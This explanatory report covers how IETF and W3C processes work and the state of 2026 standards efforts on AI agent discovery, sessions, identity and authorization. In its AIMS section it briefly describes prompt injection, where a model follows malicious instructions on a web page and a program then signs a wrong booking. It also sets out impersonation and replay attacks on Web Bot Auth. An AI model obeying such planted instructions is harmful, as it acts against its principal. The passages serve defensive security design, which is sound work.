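# Internet standards bodies as a venue for AI agent safety norms

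## What are internet standards bodies, and what force does a standard have?

Internet standards bodies are organisations that write the technical specifications the internet runs on, such as those for how a browser requests a page or how one mail server passes a message to another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains many of the protocols that carry traffic between machines, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes specifications for the web. Both publish their specifications for anyone to use but cannot require anyone to adopt them. Since 2025 they have received many proposals on how AI agents should identify themselves, how they should receive authority, and what records they should leave.

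An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as calling tools or other services, for a person or organisation, called its principal. An agent buying a train ticket, for example, has to send requests to the railway's booking system, to a payment company and perhaps to whoever runs its principal's calendar. None of these organisations built the agent, and each needs some way to decide whether to do what it asks. If each invents its own way, every agent developer has to write separate code for each organisation. W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* makes roughly this case in its mission statement, where it sees "a growing need for standardized mechanisms" as agents take part in more of the web.

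### Authentication, authorization, delegation, accountability

Nearly every proposal uses four terms: delegation, authentication, authorization and accountability. Suppose Maria is ill and gives her neighbour Tom a signed note so that he can collect her parcel from the post office. Passing him this small part of her authority is delegation. The clerk checks Tom's identity card. This is authentication, which means establishing which party is making a request. The clerk then reads the note to see whether Tom may take this particular parcel. This is authorization, which means establishing what that party is allowed to do. Tom signs the ledger so that if the parcel goes missing, people can work out who took it and on whose behalf. This provides accountability, the ability to trace an action to someone who must answer for it.

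The clerk can be certain of Tom's identity and still have no reason to hand over the parcel. The clerk also can't learn from the procedure whether Tom will open it on the way home.

An AI agent in Tom's place has no identity card. Someone could copy its note a thousand times in a second, and the agent may pass the errand on to another agent that Maria has never heard of. Most of the proposals are attempts to recreate the clerk's routine under those conditions.

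### From Internet-Draft to RFC

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) dates from 1986 and has no members. Anyone can join its mailing list discussions, and people take part as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. More than 7,000 people a year write a document, post to a list or attend one of the three annual meetings, which each last a week. The IETF says it is not neutral about values and favours decentralised control and giving power to users at the edge of the network. Most of the work happens in working groups, which have formal permission to write specifications on a stated subject.

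Suppose an engineer wants every agent to attach a signed statement of whom it acts for whenever it contacts a website. The engineer first writes an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may post on any topic they think relevant to the IETF. It has no formal status and expires after six months unless its author updates it. Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, write that such drafts may eventually turn into standards "or they may sink from sight". The draft may look official, but it represents only the engineer's view until a working group takes it up.

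Salz and Bradner's text is itself an Internet-Draft, though a working group has adopted it. It would replace the rules in *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), and it mostly folds three decades of amendments into them. According to *2026bis update* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), the draft still faced another round of comments and a management review in July 2026. A companion draft, *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, 2026), covers the IETF's working groups, of which there are more than 100.

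If no existing group covers the subject, the engineer can ask for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session at an IETF meeting, where people discuss whether to take up something new. An Area Director, who helps manage a field such as security, must approve the session and may first want to see an open mailing list, an Internet-Draft or an outline of the proposed group. A subject normally gets one BoF and never more than two. A BoF may lead to a working group or show that too few people are interested.

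A new group needs a charter, which defines what it may and may not work on. Salz describes it as a contract between the group and the IETF. Before agreeing to a charter, the Area Directors and their colleagues ask whether the goals are specific and achievable in a reasonable time, whether one or two dozen people will contribute, and whether interest extends beyond a single vendor. They also ask whether another body or an industry consortium is already developing the technology, in which case the IETF may have little influence over it, and whether the proposers merely want the IETF to "bless" something they have finished elsewhere. These last two questions are awkward for proposals about AI agents, because companies have already released their own agent protocols.

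The proposed charter goes to the Internet Architecture Board, a senior oversight body, for at least a week and then to the public for at least another week. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up chiefly of the Area Directors and the IETF's chair, then approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. The charter's wording matters for as long as the working group exists, because the group's chair can turn away any contribution outside the charter's scope.

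Once the group exists, it can adopt the engineer's draft as the basis for one of its tasks, which does not imply that the group agrees with the draft. The engineer then loses control of the text, because the editors have to write down what the group has agreed, whether or not the engineer likes it. When the text seems ready, the chair usually issues a working group last call, a final request for objections that normally runs for two weeks.

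After the document leaves the working group, the whole IETF gets its own last call, which lasts at least two weeks for a working group's proposed standard and at least four for one from outside any group. The IESG then reviews the document and the comments. It can approve the document, approve it with a different status from the one the group wanted, ask for changes, or reject it with detailed reasons. Salz thinks outright rejection is unlikely for a working group's document. Professional editors prepare an approved text, number it and publish it as an RFC, an old abbreviation of "Request for Comments". Anyone who believes a group ignored their views or made a serious technical mistake can appeal to the chair, then to the Area Director, the IESG and finally the Internet Architecture Board.

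### Rough consensus

At each of these steps, the IETF decides by rough consensus rather than by vote, partly because it has no members and so no way to say who would get a vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains the rule at length. The group has to consider and answer every objection, but it does not have to satisfy every objector, and the chair judges whether it has done enough.

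Resnick describes two cases in which five people outweigh a hundred. In the first, a hundred people support a protocol, but five point out that it will congest the network and has no means of backing off. If nobody answers their objection, there is no rough consensus. In the second, five experts choose a well-understood algorithm over the objection of a colleague who prefers a more elegant one. That colleague recruits a hundred people, mostly from the same company, to post messages supporting the elegant algorithm. The chair asks each of them for new information and nobody replies, so the original decision stands.

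A show of hands therefore decides nothing. A chair may ask for one or, by IETF custom, ask the people in the room to hum for the option they prefer, but the chair uses the result only to decide where to start the discussion. If option A gets the louder hum, the chair invites those who dislike A to explain what is wrong with it, and a single fatal flaw can still rule it out. Resnick also refuses to count it as consensus when objectors give up from exhaustion, or when two camps agree to drop their objections to each other's ideas, because neither resolves the technical problem.

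Resnick wrote the document because practice was slipping from this principle, with more and more decisions "indistinguishable from voting", but the document changes no rules. The rules themselves are looser than the principle. Salz's 2026 draft still lets a group determine consensus by a show of hands if the group has agreed to work that way. It also advises that a meeting's outcome holds if a hundred people attended and only a few on the mailing list disagree. That is hard to reconcile with the example of the five objectors and the congested network. Much seems to depend on the chair's technical judgement and on whether anyone appeals.

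Under this rule, a large company should not be able to get its way on a proposal about agents by sending more staff, and one outsider with a sound objection can hold up a text that everybody else wants. The objection has to be informed and technical, so a crowd of people saying that agents are dangerous would count for very little.

### What the label on an RFC means

Publishing a document as an RFC does not make it a standard. This has long confused people. Crocker (1995), in *Not All RFCs are Standards*, reported that about every six months someone questioned the sense of putting standards and other documents in one series. The IETF's *About RFCs* explains that five streams can publish RFCs, but only the IETF stream can publish standards. Every document in that stream needs rough consensus, including those not labeled as standards. An Independent Submission comes through a different stream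 and does not have IETF consensus behind it.

Salz and Bradner describe the labels as follows.

| Label | What the document is | What the IETF requires |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed Standard | The entry level of the standards track: a stable specification with its main design choices settled | Consensus and IESG approval, but usually no working implementation |
| Internet Standard | The top level of the standards track | At least six months as a Proposed Standard, two or more independent implementations that work together, and widespread deployment |
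| Best Current Practice | The community's agreed view of how to run something, including the IETF itself | Much the same review as a Proposed Standard, in a single step |
| Informational | Material of general interest, not a standard | IESG review |
| Experimental | A record of research or development work, not a standard | IESG review |

Under the requirements in the first row, the engineer's signed statement could become a Proposed Standard before any agent had sent one. The IESG can choose to require practical experience first if a specification could seriously affect how the internet operates.

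Specifications often mark their binding parts with a few capitalized words, which Bradner (1997) defined in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, provided the implementer first understands and weighs the consequences. MAY marks an optional item. Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, clarified that the words have these meanings only in capitals, and that a text can impose requirements without using them.

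If a specification reads "an agent MUST attach a signed statement of whom it acts for", an agent that omits the statement does not conform to it. The omission may still be legal, and perhaps nobody will notice it. The capitals also don't give the document any more standing, since an engineer can fill a first draft with MUSTs.

Bradner told standards writers to use words like MUST sparingly, and only where systems need a rule to work together or where the rule limits behaviour that could cause harm. His example is a machine that resends its messages too often, which is a modest harm. Still, preventing harm has been an accepted reason for a MUST since 1997, so a rule that restrains agents would not be improper merely because its purpose is safety.

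### The W3C's route

The W3C, unlike the IETF, has members, chiefly organisations, and a permanent staff. Its Working Groups produce its finished standards, which it calls Recommendations. Work on agents can also start in a Community Group. According to W3C's *FAQ*, anyone can propose one, and it launches once five people click to support it. Joining is free, and the group chooses its own subject. Its reports are not W3C standards, and W3C asks participants not to call them "draft standards" or suggest that it endorses them. The agent protocol group that W3C hosts is a Community Group, although its plans include agent identity, authentication and authorization. A headline that pairs "W3C" with "AI agents" may therefore refer only to a Community Group's work.

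A Working Group can take up a Community Group's report and start developing it into a standard. *Process 2025* (Daoust, 2025) sets out the stages: a First Public Working Draft, further Working Drafts, a Candidate Recommendation and then a Recommendation. To reach Candidate Recommendation, a draft needs a decision by the group and approval by W3C's staff. The final step also requires a review by the Advisory Committee, on which the member organisations have representatives. In August 2025, W3C removed a stage near the end, the Proposed Recommendation, to save administrative steps (W3C, 2025).

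At the Candidate stage, developers test whether they can implement a specification. On 6 August 2026, a W3C Working Group published a Candidate Recommendation, DID Resolution v1, for looking up "decentralized identifiers", which need no central registry. It needs two independent implementations of every feature before it can become a Recommendation, as PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026) reported. The IETF requires two implementations only for the upper level of its standards track.

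### Other organisations

Four other organizations come up repeatedly in work on agents. The OpenID Foundation is a nonprofit that maintains OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects that competing companies develop together. ITU-T is the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose core members are states. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency that publishes measurement standards and security guidance.

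### Why anyone follows a voluntary standard

The IETF calls its standards voluntary and says it has no power to control "or even patrol" the internet. A specification takes effect only when the people who build and run systems write it into their code.

Companies follow a standard mostly because other companies do. Suppose the engineer's signed statement has become a Proposed Standard. Agent developers have little reason to add it until websites check for it, and websites have little reason to check until agents send it. If a few large hotel booking sites then start refusing agents that arrive without one, developers who want their agents to book rooms there have to conform, even though no standards body has ordered them to. Governments and customers can also require a standard by law or contract.

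Refusal works only on agents that identify themselves as agents. A developer can leave out the identifying statement and let the software pass for a person using a browser, and the booking site then has to detect the deception some other way.

A specification can also be widely adopted before any standards body takes it up. Salz and Bradner acknowledge that a company's own specification may become so widely used that the internet community treats it as a standard, even though the company developed it privately and still controls it. The IETF can refer to such a specification in its documents, or develop it further if the owner hands over control of future changes. Otherwise the company keeps final control over its protocol, and one of the IETF's stated principles is to leave alone protocols it is not responsible for.

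## Which groups are working on AI agents, and what have they agreed to do?

Companies had already released several protocols for AI agents when two engineers, Jonathan Rosenberg of Five9 and Cullen Jennings of Cisco, drew up a first plan for IETF work on the subject. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), dated 5 May 2025, divides agent communication into three kinds: between a person and an agent, between an agent and an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and between two agents. Rosenberg and Jennings saw no obvious need for new standards between people and agents, because people already reach agents by phone, chat and video. They saw more need for work on standards where an agent deals with another organisation's API or agent. For example, an AI travel agent might use a customer's own airline accounts to compare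 fares, or pass the customer on to the airline's agent to book a seat.

Rosenberg and Jennings also surveyed what companies had built. Anthropic was leading the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. Google was leading Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents exchange messages and tasks, and Cisco was leading a framework called AGNTCY. The three projects partly overlapped. Rosenberg and Jennings didn't propose replacing any of them, and wrote that their main aim was to prepare for possible work at the IETF.

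That November, Rosenberg and a colleague held a side meeting at the IETF's gathering in Montreal, which drew 125 people in person and about as many online. The colleague described it in *Agentic AI communications*, an IETF blog post of 22 January 2026 with a disclaimer that it gives only the writer's opinions. The post's main example is booking a dinner in Shenzhen. A person's agent has to find the restaurant's booking agent, tell it enough to get a table without telling it everything, and perhaps pay with the person's card. The person should still be able to stop the booking, but an agent that asks for approval at every step may wear its user out. The colleague wanted a working group to standardise some building blocks for such tasks.

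The organisers already had a draft charter. In January, Dave Raggett of W3C listed its three planned documents: an informational framework, a protocol for long-lived sessions, and a protocol for collaboration between agents that would probably build on A2A. By June, the collaboration protocol no longer appeared as a separate item.

In June 2026 the IETF's *BOF Requests* also listed a request for a session on agent-to-agent discovery, which the IETF had declined in 2025, and a pending request for one on a global agent registry. In March 2026 the IETF held a session in Shenzhen to coordinate the various efforts. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, its purpose was to summarise work inside and outside the IETF and identify what the IETF could pursue, without forming a group. The IETF then approved three birds-of-a-feather (BoF) sessions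 on agents for its July meeting in Vienna: DAWN, agentproto and DMSC. Only DAWN has a confirmed charter.

### DAWN: finding an agent

DAWN, an active IETF working group, deals with discovery, the step in which a program finds an agent and learns how to contact it. The IETF had approved the group's charter by 22 October 2026. The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) sets out a much narrower task than some of the group's supporters wanted.

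Adrian Farrel, who later co-chaired the BoF, made the original request. *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities* (Farrel, 2026) covered many kinds of software components that need to find each other without prior configuration. The later name, Discovery of Agents With Names, keeps the acronym DAWN but omits workloads and entities.

At the BoF on 21 July, people argued mostly about how far a search should reach. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), Eric Rescorla asked whether a program should be able to ask the entire internet who can translate French into English. He thought discovery on that scale was not plausible, and Rosenberg called it unsolvable. Benjamin Schwartz suggested that the useful part was closer to asking a local network "Can anyone here print a PDF?", which engineers may have already solved. Jari Arkko suggested starting with discovery from a party that the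 searcher already knows and trusts.

Participants also argued about trust, which the proposed charter excluded. Usama Sardar objected that excluding it made little sense for discovery at internet scale, where some agents would be malicious. Rachid Bouziane wanted to define trust before defining discovery. Éric Vyncke, the responsible Area Director, insisted on a narrow scope so that the group could finish something. At the end, Vyncke was unsure whether the IETF would charter a group, but he felt "way more positive" than before. He thought a group might be ready for the San Francisco meeting in November if participants could settle the text on the mailing list by September.

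The charter reached the IESG, the IETF's steering group, in August, and on the 31st Roman Danyliw blocked it from going to wider review. The IETF's ballot record gives his reasons. The draft allowed discovery only within a local network, within an organisation or "between organizations", and Danyliw asked how that last category differed from the internet. The draft also required the working group to "consider" confidentiality and integrity, which seemed to leave the group free to ignore both.

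The approved charter is firmer on these points. It covers three situations: finding the agents in a shop over its local network, finding those available to a company's employees, and finding those of a named organisation over the public internet when the parties already have a trust relationship. The last is close to Arkko's suggestion. The group must also protect the integrity of discovery information, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed in transit. The charter drops the requirement to consider confidentiality, which matters less for information meant to be public.

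DAWN will write a standards-track protocol that lets a program learn an agent's type and address, the protocols it uses and the services it offers. The group will consider building on the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names like example.org into network addresses. Its scope excludes ranking agents or choosing between them, cataloguing their detailed capabilities, and searching the wider internet.

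The August draft put "stable identifiers" for agents out of scope. Charles Eckel, another Area Director, welcomed the draft's exclusions because they kept DAWN focused and left identity and authorization to other efforts. The approved charter replaces "stable identifiers" with "identity management" and also excludes ways of managing or evaluating trust beyond the secure exchange of content. A later charter could take up these subjects.

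With only DAWN's protocol, a program could find example.org's booking agent and detect tampering with its listing, but could not determine whether the agent was honest or was the same one that took a booking last month. Naveed Ihsanullah had warned at the BoF that many designs rely on identities staying constant or becoming available later. He wanted DAWN to name the identity and accountability properties it depends on, and decide who would provide them, before anyone started on the protocol. Under its charter, the group is to coordinate with others working on identity, but it is also expected to work on the architecture and protocol in parallel.

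In August, the IETF circulated proposed milestones with an earlier version of DAWN's charter. Under those milestones, DAWN would send the protocol to the IESG in December 2027 and could send the architecture document a month later. Even if the group meets those dates, a published standard is unlikely before 2028.

### agentproto: support for a group, but not for its scope

The agentproto proposal concerns what happens after an agent has found another agent or a tool. In *Agent Communication Protocols*, Krishnan (2026) asked for a working group with two main tasks. The first was to define a protocol for sessions, which are long-lived exchanges in which the participants keep track of their shared work. The second was to write a framework for combining that protocol with existing ones for identity, authorization and transport. Nine people backed the request, including employees of Alibaba, Nokia,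 Huawei and China Mobile.

At the BoF on 23 July, supporters of the session protocol gave the example of an agent arranging a business trip through several other agents and services. If the user cancels the hotel but keeps the flight, the cancellation has to reach every agent and service working on the hotel, ahead of any large data transfer in progress, without affecting the flight. The supporters argued that HTTP, the web's basic protocol, doesn't solve this because it treats each request separately. Their protocol would sit below MCP and A2A and above the protocols that carry the data.

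The IETF's attendance list for the session has 368 names. The chairs took eight shows of hands, recorded in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026):

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
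| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People supported forming a group "with this charter" by three to one, just after rejecting the charter's scope by more than three to one. The question on scope drew 202 answers and the one on forming a group drew 210. If everyone who answered the first also answered the second, at least 68 people wanted the group but thought its scope was wrong. Presumably they expected to fix the text later. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the presenters, cautioned afterwards that asking whether the scope was correct is different from asking whether it was complete. That might explain some of the votes, but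 the discussion shows that people disagreed about what the group should build.

Several people doubted that agents needed a new session protocol. Richard Barnes thought managing sessions looked like a problem for applications, and pointed out that the web, email and other familiar protocols work without a pause function. Mark Nottingham asked why a protocol would handle sessions better than the programs at either end. Maxwell Gerber noted that the next version of MCP would remove protocol-level sessions. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities behind MCP and A2A, which already manage sessions and context at scale, would rebuild their systems on an IETF protocol.

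Rosenberg took MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that a new protocol was needed. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, described dozens of agent frameworks that each carry messages in their own way, so developers have to write custom code for every pairing. Developers may have a real problem and still prefer to solve it within the protocols they already use.

Ted Hardie's proposal won the most support from other speakers. He wanted to drop the idea of a session layer and thought the real task was to pass context (roughly, the information that participants need to continue a task) among several parties that don't fully trust one another. For example, an agent might need to give another company the details of a hotel booking without sharing everything else it knows about the traveller. Rosenberg said the reframing helped and started calling the proposal a context management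 protocol. Brian Trammell agreed that this approach could lead to something useful, but warned that the phrase "context propagation" would confuse AI researchers. He wanted the smallest set of functions that would make the new interactions work.

Participants did not reach similar agreement on the framework. Hardie wanted to write it first. Arnaud Taddei opposed it and wanted the group to focus on multimodal communication, meaning exchanges that mix text, audio, video and other data. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping it and waiting until somebody had built a proof of concept. He worried that authorization information would pile up as a task passed from agent to agent, and that nobody had shown this could be done safely. Suresh Krishnan replied that the framework would only show how outputs from other IETF groups fit together, and that he expected the OAuth group to handle what an agent may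 do. The draft charter also put the security of agents' behaviour out of scope, over an objection from Altanai Bisht.

The poll on implementation is probably the most worrying for the proposal. Only 110 people answered it, and 42 said yes, compared with 137 who were willing to write or review documents. Nobody has to adopt an IETF standard, so enthusiasm for reviewing drafts matters little unless developers will write the code. The result doesn't prove that such developers are missing, because many people who build agents were surely not in the room, and the chairs added the question during the session. Encouragingly, someone from the MCP project had submitted a change to the draft charter.

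None of these polls was binding, and only the IESG can charter the group. Blair Hayes nevertheless wrote on the news site Forkast that participants had voted "154-51 to charter" it. The minutes are a draft that co-chair Orie Steele compiled with Anthropic's Claude from human notes, chat messages and slides, so the summaries of who said what may change.

The BoF ended with plans for a new mailing list and further work on the charter. The IETF met again in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, but agentproto's last confirmed status is still a proposal without a charter. DAWN's October charter names AGENTPROTO as a group to coordinate with, but this isn't evidence of approval, since the IETF also uses such names for proposed groups.

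### Groups working on identity and authorization

DAWN and agentproto both leave identity and authorization largely to existing IETF groups. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) works on how running software proves its identity to other software. In late August, it was partway through adopting an individual draft on authentication and authorization for AI agents, according to Eckel's ballot comment. This work may matter more for safety than anything in the agentproto charter, though it has attracted far less press.

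The OAuth group maintains the protocol that lets people give one service access to their account at another without sharing a password. Several people in Vienna expected the group to deal with agents' permissions, but Kathleen Moriarty said that OAuth had been found not to fit and that people had proposed alternatives.

Web Bot Auth has the more specific job of developing cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). A separate group, AIPREF, gives publishers a way to state how AI systems may use their content. Flanagan, a digital identity consultant, finds less direct duplication between the IETF and W3C than one might expect. That seems fair for these two IETF groups, whose tasks are easy to tell apart. The claim is harder to make for agentproto, since many people in Vienna asked what it would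 add to MCP and A2A.

A proposal called AUDIT, on tracing what agents do with delegated authority, was still waiting for a decision on its BoF request in June.

Aijun Wang first requested a DMSC BoF in early 2025, when the initials stood for "Distributed Micro Services Communication", and the IETF declined. The IETF also declined a request a year later, when they stood for "Dynamic Multi-agents Secured Collaboration". It approved the June 2026 request, also about secure collaboration among multiple agents, for the Vienna meeting. The agentproto chairs' IETF slides list the session as a BoF that was not meant to form a working group. Hayes reports that it ended in a quiet exit, but the article is weak evidence because it mistook a show of hands for a chartering vote. DMSC has no confirmed charter.

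### W3C's Community Groups

W3C's visible work on agent communication is in Community Groups, which cannot issue W3C standards. The W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from August 2025 by subject* (2025) shows that the AI Agent Protocol Community Group published first drafts of a protocol and of its use cases that month, and held two meetings. The group's public mailing list was much quieter by the following summer. The W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from June 2026 by date* (2026) contains four messages, three of them calendar notices, the last of which cancelled a meeting. Members may be working elsewhere, so the quiet list doesn't show that the group has stopped.

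The Semantic Agent Communication Community Group is working on a shared formal vocabulary, so that agents from different developers attach the same meaning to a message. Its charter has a heading for "normative specifications", which usually means binding technical requirements, but the group will publish only Community Group Reports. Another effort, on how agents could share stored memories, was only starting in June 2026, when its organiser posted a draft charter for approval to a W3C mailing list (*public-ai-agent-memory-interop@w3.org from June 2026 by date*, 2026).

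None of this work is confirmed to have moved to a W3C Working Group. A Working Group did produce the specification for decentralized identifiers, which agents could use, but that specification is not a protocol for agents.

### Status in December 2026

The table gives the latest confirmed status of each effort. Where it has no date, none is confirmed.

| Group | Subject | Status | Next milestone |
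|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN (IETF) | Finding agents and learning how to contact them | Active working group; charter approved by 22 October 2026 | Protocol to the IESG, proposed for December 2027 |
| agentproto (IETF) | Sessions and shared context | BoF on 23 July 2026; no confirmed charter | Agreement on a revised scope |
| DMSC (IETF) | Secure collaboration among agents | Two requests declined; BoF approved for July 2026 | A charter proposal, if supporters continue |
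| WIMSE (IETF) | Identity of running software | Working group; was adopting an agent draft in August 2026 | Completing the adoption |
| OAuth (IETF) | Delegated authorization | Working group | Decisions on proposals for agents |
| Web Bot Auth (IETF) | Authenticating automated visitors to websites | Working group | Completing its specifications |
| AUDIT (IETF) | Tracing delegated actions | BoF request pending in June 2026 | Decision on the request |
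| AI Agent Protocol (W3C) | Communication between agents | Community Group; first drafts in August 2025 | Community Group Report |
| Semantic Agent Communication (W3C) | Shared vocabulary for agents | Community Group | Community Group Reports |

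## How would an agent show what it is and whom it acts for?

DAWN's protocol would let a program find a hotel's booking agent but wouldn't show whether to trust it. The hotel has the same problem with agents that contact it. Suppose Maria asks an AI travel agent to book her a room, and the company that runs the agent owns the domain travel.example. The hotel receives a request from software it doesn't recognize. It may want to know which company runs the software, whether this is the agent that booked a room last month, and whether Maria asked for the room.

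Engineers have proposed three main designs, all of which use the same cryptography. The agent's software signs messages with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The hotel can therefore confirm that the sender holds a particular key. The designs differ in how the hotel links that key to a name, and in what the name refers to.

### Treating the agent as a workload

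To engineers, a "workload" is software running for a specific purpose, such as a payment service in a data centre. Large companies already give their workloads identities so that the programs can recognise one another. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI agents. The WIMSE group has since adopted the draft, which continues as AIMS (Agent Identity Management System). Kasselman defended the approach at a WIMSE meeting in June. According to the minutes (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026), he argued that AI is software, that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols unnecessarily, and that they need to solve identity before they can reason about authorization.

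For Maria's booking, travel.example would first give its agent an identifier such as `wimse://travel.example/agents/booking`. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) defines the format. Here, `travel.example` names a trust domain, a group of systems that share the same security rules, and the company chooses what follows it. AIMS also accepts identifiers that begin with `spiffe://`, which come from SPIFFE, an older system that many companies already run. Neither kind of identifier proves anything by itself, since anyone can type one into a request.

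When the agent starts, a service inside travel.example checks it, perhaps using attestation (signed evidence about the software or hardware) or the records of the platform that launched the agent. If the result satisfies the company's policy, the service issues a credential that ties the identifier to the agent's public key. The credential should expire quickly, so that a thief has little time to use it. The agent gets a replacement before it expires, and the service can repeat its checks each time.

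The agent then contacts the hotel, presents the credential and proves that it holds the private key. It can do this with mutual TLS, a form of the encryption that secures ordinary websites. Usually only the site presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the agent presents one too. Mutual TLS fails if there is a proxy between the agent and the hotel, because the proxy ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens its own to the hotel. The agent can instead sign parts of the request, or attach a signed "proof token" that includes the intended recipient and an expiry time.

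The hotel now knows that travel.example recently vouched for whoever holds this key. How much it knows about the software depends on the check at startup, which Kasselman and colleagues leave almost entirely to the company. They list "operator assertions" among the possible signals and say that one signal may be enough when the risk is low. So one agent could get its credential after a rigorous hardware check, and another because an administrator vouched for it. The credential may include the attestation evidence but doesn't have to.

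Kasselman and colleagues also list the JWT-SVID, a SPIFFE format that is a bearer credential. Anyone who has a copy can use it, so an agent that presents one has not proved that it holds a key.

The hotel also has to trust travel.example's issuing service and be able to check its signatures. For this, WIMSE uses trust anchors, which are keys or certificates that the receiver accepts as a starting point. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) associates them with particular trust domains. Rosomakho and Salowey require the receiver to check that the domain is one it expects or explicitly trusts. This arrangement suits a company's own data centre, or two companies with a contract, but is much less useful to a small hotel that has never heard of travel.example.

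AIMS forbids the language model from having access to the agent's credentials, which is probably its most important rule for safety. The agent is a program that calls the model and signs the requests. If a web page contains malicious instructions that the model follows, an attack called prompt injection, the model has no keys to reveal. The attack can still lead the program to request the wrong hotel booking, though, and the program could sign that request with a valid credential.

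None of this identifies Maria. WIMSE's charter covers the identity of running software and excludes personal identity, according to API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces. AIMS puts the user's identifier in a separate access token, which also carries the agent's permissions.

### Web Bot Auth: signing requests to strangers

Web Bot Auth is for automated clients and websites with no prior relationship. Sites currently recognise such clients mainly by their network addresses or by the User-Agent header, a line of text that gives the software's name. Any program can copy another's User-Agent, and a client on rented cloud servers shares its address range with the cloud company's other customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose using signatures instead. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. The IETF has listed their text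 as a working group document since 1 September 2026.

Under this design, travel.example publishes its agent's public key in a directory at a fixed location on its website. When the agent asks the hotel's site for a page, it adds three headers to the request. `Signature-Agent` gives the address where the hotel can find the key. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the signature's start and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key. `Signature` contains the signature.

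The hotel fetches the directory over a secure connection, picks the key with the right fingerprint and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the directory for later requests. From then on it can log, limit or block the agent by the directory's address, much as it would by a network address today.

The hotel has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it filed keys by fingerprint alone, an attacker could impersonate travel.example. The attacker would first send a request that names attacker.example, so that the hotel fetches and saves the attacker's key, then sign a second request with the same key but name travel.example. The hotel would find the key in its store, see a valid signature and attribute the request to travel.example. Because the hotel would never contact travel.example's directory, travel.example could neither notice the impersonation nor stop it by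 changing its keys.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish details such as its identity and purpose, but these are the operator's own statements.

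The signature may also cover little of the request. An agent meets the minimum requirements by signing the hotel's domain and the address of the agent's own keys, without signing the page it wants or the action it requests. A contractor who reads the hotel's server logs could copy the headers from a request for room prices and attach them to a different request to the same hotel. This would work until the signature expires, which takes about three hours in the draft's sample request and should take no more than 24. Agents should also sign the action and the page, but an agent that leaves them out still conforms. Signing the body of a request, where a booking's details would normally go, is optional too. Meunier and Major don't require it because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and because agents would have to hold each body in memory before sending it. Leaving the body unsigned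 is sensible for crawlers but seems less suitable for agents that spend money.

If someone steals the agent's key, travel.example can only remove the key from the directory and wait for every site to refresh its copy. The sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day.

The hotel doesn't need to trust travel.example in advance, but it relies on the web's domain names and certificates to fetch the right directory, so whoever controls travel.example's website controls the agent's identity. An operator with a bad reputation can also switch to a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. They also warn against drawing any conclusion from a missing signature, since most web requests have none.

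*DRAFT Charter*, an early version of the group's charter, included AI agents acting for end users but put authentication of those users out of scope. It also called for an architecture without new "choke points", where one company could decide which clients may use the web.

### Decentralized identifiers and signed statements about Maria

The third design uses two W3C technologies, decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials. A DID needs no central registry, and looking one up returns a DID document. Mobile ID World's *W3C Updates DID v1.1 Draft* explains that this document contains the public keys or other means of checking the identifier's signatures. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement about someone or something, such as "travel.example controls this agent" or "Maria allows this agent to buy a hammer".

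W3C's *Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group*, launched in April 2026, plans to combine the two. Its members want an agent to present a credential that ties it to the organisation controlling it, so that two companies can deal with each other without a prior agreement. Four days after the launch, Google's Jeffrey Yasskin (2026) reasonably asked how the group's work overlapped with Web Bot Auth. The group has no confirmed specification, but an unfinished draft from another W3C Community Group gives a complete example of an agent authenticating with a DID, and much of it looks similar to Web Bot Auth.

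In that draft's format, Maria's agent might have the identifier `did:wba:travel.example:maria`. The agent sends the hotel this identifier, the time, a random number called a nonce, and a signature that covers all three plus the hotel's domain. The hotel turns the identifier into the address of a DID document on travel.example's website, fetches the document and uses the public key in it to check the signature. If the hotel keeps a record of the nonces it has seen, it can reject any message that is sent again.

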